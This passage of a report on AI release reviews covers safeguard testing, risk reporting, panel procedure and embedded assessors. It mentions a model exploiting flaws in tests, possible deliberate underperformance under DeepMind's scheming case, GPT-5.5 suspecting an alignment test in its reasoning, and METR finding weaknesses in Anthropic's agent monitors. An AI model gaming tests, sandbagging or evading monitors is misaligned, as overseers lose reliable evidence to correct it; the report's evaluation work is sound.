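*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) tested four models against limits of 60% accuracy on chemistry questions and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o exceeded both, with 70–75% accuracy and 50% compliance. OpenAI's o1 had similar accuracy but complied less than 15% of the time, a difference that a report on chemistry knowledge alone would not have shown.

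The case study shows how to use the method, not how safe these models are. Bowen and colleagues had no access to unprotected versions, so they used questions harmless enough for the protected models to answer. They also call their thresholds arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 55%, counted as having limited dangerous knowledge, but with a threshold of 50% it would have been in the same group as o1, which needs restricted access.

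Results from before and after safeguards are added can both understate the danger, so the second result should come from people who try to beat the safeguards, not from a rerun of the capability test. McCaslin and colleagues mention a model that scored better on a test with safeguards than without them, which suggests that reruns can give odd results.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company disclosures in early 2025 and found that OpenAI's report on o1 gave results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. The EU's code now requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model, meaning one whose abilities testers have drawn out as far as they can.

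### Evaluation Cards: tracing a score to its source

Reviewers may also need to know where a score came from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines information about a test, the test run and the model in one record. The researchers based the design on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with people who produce or use evaluations.

The system places every score in a hierarchy of up to five levels, from a family of related tests down to the exact subset of questions and scoring method. For instance, it traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that test. It also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results from only one source, and scores that may not be comparable. A release report should also link each score to the decision it supports.

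Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model and scoring path, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

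These figures cover public benchmarks in general, so they don't measure the quality of release reports. Software gathered much of the information, and some apparent gaps may be information it failed to extract. Even so, a reviewer who sees a single score from the developer should probably ask whether anyone else has obtained the same score.

### A completed report for the running example

Suppose testers made 1,000 simulated attempts at serious misuse and followed each through every step. These details are invented, like the original figures.

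| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the company offer version 3.2 to all paying customers for 12 months, on its own servers only? **Recommendation: hold for more evidence.** |
| Pass rule | Release if the 95% upper bound on end-to-end risk is at most 2 in 1,000 serious attempts (0.002). Staff fixed this on March 2, a week before testing. |
| End-to-end risk | 1 in 1,000 (0.001), with an upper bound of 4.7 in 1,000 (0.0047). The bound covers chance in the tests only. |
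| Results by stage | Capability gained: 200 of 1,000. Safeguards failed: 20 of those 200. Monitoring missed: 1 of those 20. |
| Before and after safeguards | 200 in 1,000 attempts gain useful capability from the unprotected model, and 20 in 1,000 with safeguards on. Monitoring reduces this to 1 in 1,000. |
| Tests not run | Attacks in languages other than English. Attackers with more than a week to practise. |
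| Changes since testing | None to the model or safeguards. The monitoring team no longer works nights. |
| Strongest evidence against release | The attempt that beat every barrier came from the most skilled tester. Real attackers may be more skilled. |
| What would change the recommendation | Staff will run 6,000 new attempts with the current monitoring team. Release if no more than 6 get through. Return for changes if more than 12 do. |

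The estimated risk is half the limit, so a report that gave only that figure would probably lead to release. But the test was too small for the model to pass, because even if no attempt had got through, the upper bound would have been 3 in 1,000, which is above the limit. Staff could have worked this out when they wrote the pass rule. A model could pass the larger test, but one with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 would do so only about 61% of the time.

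Putting the staged and combined views side by side shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Step | Staged view: result among attempts that reached this step | 95% upper bound | Combined view: result among all attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt gains useful capability | 200 of 1,000 (0.2) | 0.22 | 200 in 1,000 (0.2) | 222 in 1,000 |
| Safeguards fail | 20 of 200 (0.1) | 0.14 | 20 in 1,000 (0.02) | 29 in 1,000 |
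| Monitoring fails | 1 of 20 (0.05) | 0.22 | 1 in 1,000 (0.001) | 4.7 in 1,000 |

Monitoring faced only 20 attempts, so its upper bound is more than four times its estimated failure rate. Testers would learn most by giving the monitoring team more attempts that have already got past the safeguards. Reviewers should not multiply the upper bounds of the three stages. The product, 6.8 in 1,000, is too pessimistic because chance is unlikely to have made all three results look so much better than the truth at once.

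Writing "1 in 1,000" next to 0.001 forces the writer to name what they are counting, which here is serious misuse attempts rather than users or years. If the company expects 50 such attempts a year, the estimate means 0.05 incidents a year, or one every 20 years on average. Keeping the same base throughout also helps, since 1 in 1,000 is easier to compare with 2 in 1,000 than with 1 in 500. This format is recommended because it should be clearer, not because of any finding about release reviewers.

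### When stages are dependent or unknown

The page has to change if the barriers tend to fail in the same cases, or if testers don't know whether they do. Both columns use the general failure rates from the earlier example of dependent stages, which are 10% for safeguards and 5% for monitoring.

| Entry | Failures overlap, and testers measured it | Testers do not know the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail | 80 of the 200 capable attempts (0.4) | 100 of all 1,000 attempts; number among capable attempts unknown |
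| Monitoring fails | 20 of the 80 attempts that beat the safeguards (0.25) | 50 of all 1,000 attempts; number among those that beat the safeguards unknown |
| End-to-end risk | 20 in 1,000 (0.02) | Between 0 and 50 in 1,000 (0 to 0.05) |
| Recommendation | Return for changes | Hold, and follow the same attempts through every step |

If the overlap is unknown, the writer should leave the conditional rates blank. Filling in the general rates would give the reassuring total of 0.001 again, and the reader would not see that it depends on an assumption.

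If nobody has tested monitoring, the report can still give an upper limit on the risk. In the original example, 20 in 1,000 attempts beat the safeguards, so the estimated risk can be no higher than that, even if monitoring misses everything. This is too high to pass, but reviewers can use it to see that monitoring would have to stop at least 18 of those 20 attempts.

### Whether to give a single risk number

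Critics of a single end-to-end figure say it gives false precision. In the completed report, even the upper bound of 4.7 in 1,000 leaves out the possibility that real attackers behave differently from testers, or that nobody tried some route to harm.

The report should include a numerical estimate of the risk and explain it. Anyone who approves a release under a risk limit has to judge that the risk is below that limit. Without a stated figure, each reviewer makes a private estimate, and people are often bad at combining probabilities in their heads. If the estimate is written down, others can at least challenge it.

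A range works well when the main uncertainty is about measurement. If the whole range is below the limit, the exact value doesn't matter for the decision. If it extends above the limit, the reviewers can see that more testing might change the result. Readers may assume the middle of the range is the most likely value, or that the range covers every kind of uncertainty, so the writer should say what it leaves out.

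Separate scenarios are better than a range when the uncertainty is about how the world works. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the barriers fail separately and 20 in 1,000 if skilled attackers tend to beat both. A range of 1 to 20 in 1,000 would hide the reason for the difference and suggest values in between that neither scenario predicts. Presenting both scenarios also shows that testing whether skilled attackers tend to beat both barriers would settle the question.

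Reviewers still have to decide how likely each scenario is. If they give the worse one a 20% chance, the average risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 in 1,000, more than twice the limit. They would need to be about 95% sure of the better scenario to bring the average down to 2 in 1,000. A writer who calls the better scenario "the central case" and puts the other in an appendix could get a dangerous model approved. The writer also chooses which scenarios to include, so someone else should be able to add one.

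When no defensible estimate of a risk exists, the report should say so. This is better than inventing a probability for, say, a new kind of unauthorised action that testers have never managed to study. But a developer could also claim that no estimate exists to avoid publishing a bad number, so the report should explain what staff tried and give the highest risk they cannot rule out. Because a missing estimate should never count as a pass, the report should also name the rule staff will use to decide the case instead, which might be a capability threshold.

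Other critics worry that a full list of parts can hide the total. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company discloses measures that create an appearance of safety without improving it much. It recommends focusing disclosure on actual safety outcomes instead of listing metrics with little practical value. A release report can do this by giving the total and the limit first, then only the parts that support or challenge them. Everything else can go in an appendix.

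Some harms should not go into the total. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose comparing AI systems in use by subtracting costs, including the expected cost of failures, from the value of the work. They include only failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. For severe failures, such as a dangerous clinical error, they set separate limits on probability, and a system that exceeds one cannot make up for it with good results elsewhere.

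Abbas and colleagues also show that which system looks better can depend on the formula. In their example, each completed request is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests at a cost of $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first has the better ratio of value to cost, 20 against 9, but the second gives more net value per request, $0.80 against $0.19. Where people disagree about how to convert costs into value, they suggest showing the results across a range of conversion rates.

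In the running example, the report could add the risk from malicious users to the risk from the model's own unauthorised actions if both lead to the same kind of serious incident. If one could cause deaths and the other only minor financial losses, the report should list them separately, each with its own limit.

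## Running the review so that like cases are decided alike

Two panels can read the same release report and reach different decisions, and so can one panel on different days. A fixed procedure should reduce that variation. The steps below come from research on group decisions and from reviews of AI safety cases, though nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on real releases.

1. Name the decider. One person makes the decision and answers for it. Everyone else advises.
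2. Fix the rule. The decider writes down the question, the pass rule and the possible decisions before the results arrive.
3. Have reviewers judge alone. Each one reads the evidence and writes down a decision, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's.
4. Have them estimate the residual risk. Only then do they open the developer's estimate and recommendation.
5. Discuss the differences. The chair starts where reviewers disagree most, and the decider speaks last.
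6. Review the whole risk. Reviewers combine the routes to harm and compare the total with the overall limit, even if every part has passed.
7. Record the decision, including the reasons, any dissent and the conditions of release.
8. Set triggers for reopening it, such as a changed safeguard, a serious incident or a rise in use.

The rule also has to specify which results count. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. When human reviewers threw out successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If the limit were 10 hours, two honest panels could reach opposite decisions because only one had made that correction.

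Because reviewers are asked for their own estimate first, staff should give them the underlying results before the one-page summary, which contains the developer's total and recommendation. The reviewers' job is to choose the assumptions, and software can do the multiplication.

Suppose three reviewers of the running example put the risk at 1, 1.5 and 12 in 1,000. The third expects skilled attackers to get past both the safeguards and the monitoring. The panel can now discuss that assumption and ask for it to be tested. If the meeting had opened with the developer's figure of 1 in 1,000, the third reviewer might have kept quiet.

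A trigger can also be a number. If the misuse budget is 0.06 serious incidents a year, as in the earlier example, and the risk per attempt is 0.001, the company should reopen the decision once it expects more than 60 attempts a year.

### Independent judgments

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are shared, as with AI judges. Suppose each of five reviewers is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 4.5 points. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7.7 points. Reviewers who hear each other's views before giving their own are likely to be closer to the second case.

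In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. Those students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Release reviewers can share more than a number, so discussion may help them more than it helped these students. That is a reason to keep the discussion but hold it after each reviewer has judged the case alone.

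*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) extends the idea to the parts of a decision. Under its mediating assessments protocol, the decision-makers first choose a handful of separate questions that bear on the decision. People then answer each question on its own evidence, as independently as possible of the other answers. Nobody argues for an overall conclusion until all the answers are in. The decision-makers then consider them together and use their judgement, including their intuition, to decide.

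The protocol is modelled on structured job interviews, in which the interviewer scores several traits separately before forming an overall view. These interviews predict job performance better than free-form ones. That is fairly good evidence for using the method in hiring, where employers can later see how people perform, but only indirect evidence for using it in release decisions.

The protocol needs two changes for a release review. Reviewers shouldn't let an overall impression override a failure that is blocking under the pass rule. They also have to answer whether safeguards and monitoring fail on the same attacks, because separate answers about each can't show this.

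### Comparing similar cases

People often find it easier to compare two things than to judge one by itself. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested whether comparison makes judgments more consistent. They had 643 online participants, each working alone, estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways.

| Way of reviewing | Estimates changed | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in agreement |
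|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with a computer's estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| In random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| In selected pairs | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| In selected pairs, with a note that most people would disagree | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

Comparing pairs of apartments improved agreement, measured as how close a person's estimate was to the group's average, only when the pairs pointed people to a likely mistake. Software selected these pairs by looking for apartments that the participant had ranked in the opposite order from the one most people would choose. Reviewing apartments one at a time or in random pairs produced no significant gain.

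Staff could do something similar before a release decision by looking for an earlier case that seems to conflict with the current one. If the company held back a model last year at 3 in 1,000 and reviewers now want to release one at 4 in 1,000, they should have to explain the difference. A second meeting just to reread the same file would probably achieve little.

The computer's estimates helped most, but the researchers had trained the software on actual sale listings. A release panel has no list of models whose true risks are known. A company also has few past decisions to compare, and if those were too lenient, matching them would make the next one too lenient as well.

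### How earlier approvals weaken later gates

By the last gate, a company may have spent months and a lot of money on a model, and the people deciding may have already approved it twice. This may lead to escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive handing out research money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive the first round, while others took over after someone else had chosen. Both groups then learned how that division had done and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million, and those who had taken over gave it about $9 million.

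*Escalation of Commitment During New Product Development* (Schmidt and Calantone, 2002) reports an experiment in which managers decided whether to keep funding a new product that was failing. Compared with managers who had taken over the project, those who had started it were less likely to see that it was failing, more committed to it, and more likely to keep funding it. If the same happens in a release review, giving the same decision-makers more test results may not be enough, because they could underestimate how bad the results are.

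Finishing a project can be right even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a company has spent $6 million on a model, needs $2 million more to launch it, and expects $5 million in revenue. Finishing now brings in $3 million more than it costs. But if the launch would also cause an expected $4 million of harm to other people, the company should stop. The $6 million is gone either way, and reviewers who release the model to avoid "wasting" it are escalating their commitment.

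Both experiments involved money and fictional companies. They support the idea that personal responsibility affects later decisions, but they don't show how often it changes a safety decision.

### The Challenger launch review

Commitment to a launch undermined the safety review of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch if the rubber seals in the boosters' joints were colder than 53°F. That was the lowest temperature at any earlier launch, and the forecast was for much colder weather. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its recommendation. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch,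 killing all seven people on board.

NASA had found damaged seals after flights before the Challenger accident but kept approving launches. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, although the crew may only have been lucky. An engineer told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. He felt that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe.

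The Rogers Commission found that the most senior officials who approved the Challenger launch didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. If NASA had required that written dissent reach these officials, they would at least have known to ask about it.

The way people selected the evidence made matters worse. In that evening's discussion, they compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. When the commission looked at all the flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

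The commission's account is a good reason to check who receives the objections and which results staff have left out. However, one disaster is not enough to tell how often this kind of review fails, and the warning signs are easier to see in hindsight.

### New deciders and the burden of proof

One remedy is to have different people decide at later gates. In Staw's experiment and in Schmidt and Calantone's, people who had not made the first choice committed less to it. In the earlier example of three partly overlapping gates, 14.4% of unsafe systems passed all three. If new deciders cut the last gate's miss rate from 80% to 50%, that share would fall to 9% (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5).

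These figures are invented, and the real gain could be much smaller. New deciders at the same company may face the same launch date and chief executive. They also know less about the system, so they may defer to the people who approved it before. A reasonable compromise is to let the earlier deciders explain the evidence but not vote.

Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on those who favor release, so that an unresolved doubt leads to a hold. How strong the proof must be depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose a false release is 20 times as harmful as a false hold, and p is the chance that the system is unsafe. The expected harm is 20p from releasing and 1 − p from holding, so the company should release only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If objectors instead had to show that the system was more likely unsafe than safe, the company could release it even with p at 40%.

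OpenAI applied this kind of rule in August 2026 when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. The rule leads to more holds on models that are safe to release, which is acceptable only if the company has honestly weighed that error against releasing a dangerous model. The rule also does little if the people under pressure to launch can decide what counts as proof. Support for it comes from argument and from cases like Challenger, not from experiments on release reviewers.

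### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* followed several of these steps. They began by reading separately. When they later checked the logic of DeepMind's argument, two of them took one branch each and then criticised each other's work.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias of the people who had written the argument that it was. They worked out their own routes to harm before weighing DeepMind's claim about stealth. They also defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

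The reviewers then asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. They expressed this in words rather than numbers because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been very subjective.

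They gave three arguments for the opposite conclusion. First, the tests could not show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly. Second, DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it, although AI systems can work faster than people can check. Third, testing a product is not enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and manages it.

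The reviewers recommend that people consider estimating residual risk before reading the developer's assessment. This case could not test that advice, because DeepMind listed weaknesses in its own argument but did not quantify the remaining risk. It also did not explain why that risk was acceptable. A release panel in that position should wait for more evidence, since it would have no risk estimate to compare with its limit.

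Another gap was how long the argument would stay valid. DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities that its safety case says the model lacks, because they also make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate the case. A company would then know when to reopen its decision.

A four person-month review is long for a company that wants to launch. But the reviewers found some of the most serious problems very early. They say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case then and asked for the missing information. A panel can do the same by checking the scope and definitions before it reads the test results.

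Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the review method, so the paper's favourable assessment of it isn't independent. A team that sets out to find faults will usually find some, so the decision-maker still has to judge which ones would change the decision.

### RobotCorp: testing the decider's understanding

A panel can follow every step and still hand its findings to someone who doesn't understand them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes requiring the decision-maker to demonstrate understanding. Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, playing roles at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people.

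RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to write robot software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team first found that the company couldn't rely on DeepMind's safety case, because it covered use inside Google and concerned much larger disasters. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million in damage, compared with the $1 billion that external reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. The team then narrowed the plan to an agent used only by product developers, added controls, and changed the decision to whether to invest further.

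The decider then writes a statement claiming to understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company is asking this question instead of another. RobotCorp, for example, could also raise productivity by training its engineers. The decider has to support the statement by passing tests of five abilities:

| Ability | Example of a test |
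|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the argument for human oversight, without notes, to someone who doesn't know it. The listener must be able to restate it. |
| Reason | Close the safety case and rebuild the ways in which bad code could lead to harm. |
| Predict | An expert proposes a change, such as halving the number of people who check code. The decider records which claims would weaken before seeing the answer. |
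| Challenge | Find two or three errors that an expert has planted, without knowing how many there are. |
| Revise | Assume that a key measurement is unreliable and name the smallest change that would repair the argument. |

The prediction test looks especially useful because the decider can't pass by repeating the report. In one version, the decider must make correct or well-reasoned predictions for at least five of six hidden changes.

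The decider also lists what they do not understand and says whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must fill the gap, give good reasons for relying on someone else, or refuse to decide. One participant claimed to understand the safety argument well enough to approve more investment, but listed three such gaps. One was how well the oversight controls worked, which the participant had never been able to measure. Under the method's rules, the participant could not approve the investment until someone had dealt with all three gaps.

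Nobody took the tests, so we don't know whether they can distinguish a decider who understands from one who prepares well. The exercise suggests that writing the statement can expose ignorance, since participants found gaps even after working on the argument themselves. A real chief executive may rely on a chain of people, each trusting the next, and the paper leaves open how to justify that trust. A decider who passes could still make the wrong decision by understanding a risk but accepting too much of it.

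### Outside and embedded assessors

Some assessors work from outside the company, while embedded assessors work inside it with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded assessors. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| | Outside assessors | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the model through an online interface, sometimes with its written reasoning | Internal systems, staff and records |
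| Independence | Distance from the company's staff, but reliance on what the company sends | A fuller view of the company, but close contact with the people they assess |
| Timing | Usually before a public launch | At any stage, if they stay permanently |
| Power to escalate | Whatever their agreement allows | Whatever their agreement allows |

Outside testers often have enough access to test the final version of a model, and they can sometimes see more than its scores. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests models, read its models' reasoning in evaluations. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison cases. Without access to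 the reasoning, the result would have looked more reassuring than it was.

Embedded assessors are better placed to judge risks that depend on how the company works. In the running example, an outside team could estimate the capability figure but would struggle to check how monitoring works in actual use.

METR carried out the first such assessment at a leading AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which took six days instead of the planned two. Even inside the company, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the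 infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Independence is harder to protect when assessors spend months with the same colleagues. Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and having colleagues outside the company check their findings. American law bars some senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Such rules are harder to apply in AI because few people have the necessary skills.

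Timing can also bias the evidence. A company that decides when to invite assessors may invite them when it expects a good result. A permanent team avoids this and can watch a model change during training, when it may show worrying behaviour that the finished model no longer shows. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded assessment, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access.

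Neither kind of assessor can normally stop a release. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal process for what would happen if the company refused to fix a problem. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could remove any nonpublic information from the report except an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to control their own reports and to take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body. A release review could also require the decider to answer an assessor's objection in writing before launch.

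The evidence for embedded assessment comes from two short engagements, so most of its expected benefits are still untested. Developers could use outside teams for model tests and embedded teams for monitoring and internal controls, and send both sets of findings directly to whoever makes the release decision.

### Checking whether decisions are consistent

A company can measure whether the layout of its reports changes its decisions. It can randomly assign reviewers with similar expertise to two panels and give both the same dossiers, some from past reviews and some invented. One panel reads each dossier as a combined report, and the other reads it in stages. Staff then count the dossiers on which one panel would decide to release and the other to hold.

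But people disagree even when they read the same thing. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which pathologists assessed the same tissue samples twice, and their two assessments correlated at only 0.61. The company therefore needs another matched panel to read the combined reports. It can also send a panel some of its old dossiers months later, with the names changed, to see how often its members change their minds.

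Suppose the company uses 60 dossiers. The two panels that read combined reports disagree on 12 dossiers, and the staged panel disagrees with the first combined panel on 21. About 12 of those 21 disagreements would probably have happened without staging, so the estimated effect of staging is the other nine, or 15% of the dossiers.

The company can learn more from the direction of the reversals. Suppose that in 16 of the 21 cases the staged panel released the system and the combined panel did not, and that the opposite happened in the other five. If neither format favoured release, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2.7% of the time. This would be fairly good evidence that the company's staged reports lead to more releases, though different panels or dossiers might give another result.

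This still doesn't tell the company which format is better. Suppose all 60 dossiers are invented, so that staff know that 30 of the systems are below the risk limit and 30 are above it:

| | Combined report | Staged report |
|---|---|---|
| Systems released | 24 | 35 |
| False holds | 10 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| False releases | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

The staged panel makes fewer errors than the combined report, 11 against 14, but twice as many false releases. Moving to the combined report would prevent four false releases and cause seven more false holds. That is worthwhile if a false release is more than 1.75 times as bad as a false hold, which seems likely for severe harms.

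With three panels of three people and an hour for each dossier, the check would take 540 hours of reviewers' time. Reviewers may also behave differently when they know no real launch depends on their decision, and an exercise can't easily reproduce months of commitment to a project.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. If every panel released all 60 systems, there would be no reversals but 30 false releases. Panels could also agree because they all trust the same faulty test or the same lenient limit. The company should therefore include cases with known answers and count errors as well as reversals. Even then, it would learn only how well its panels handle the kinds of danger that the dossiers' writers anticipated.
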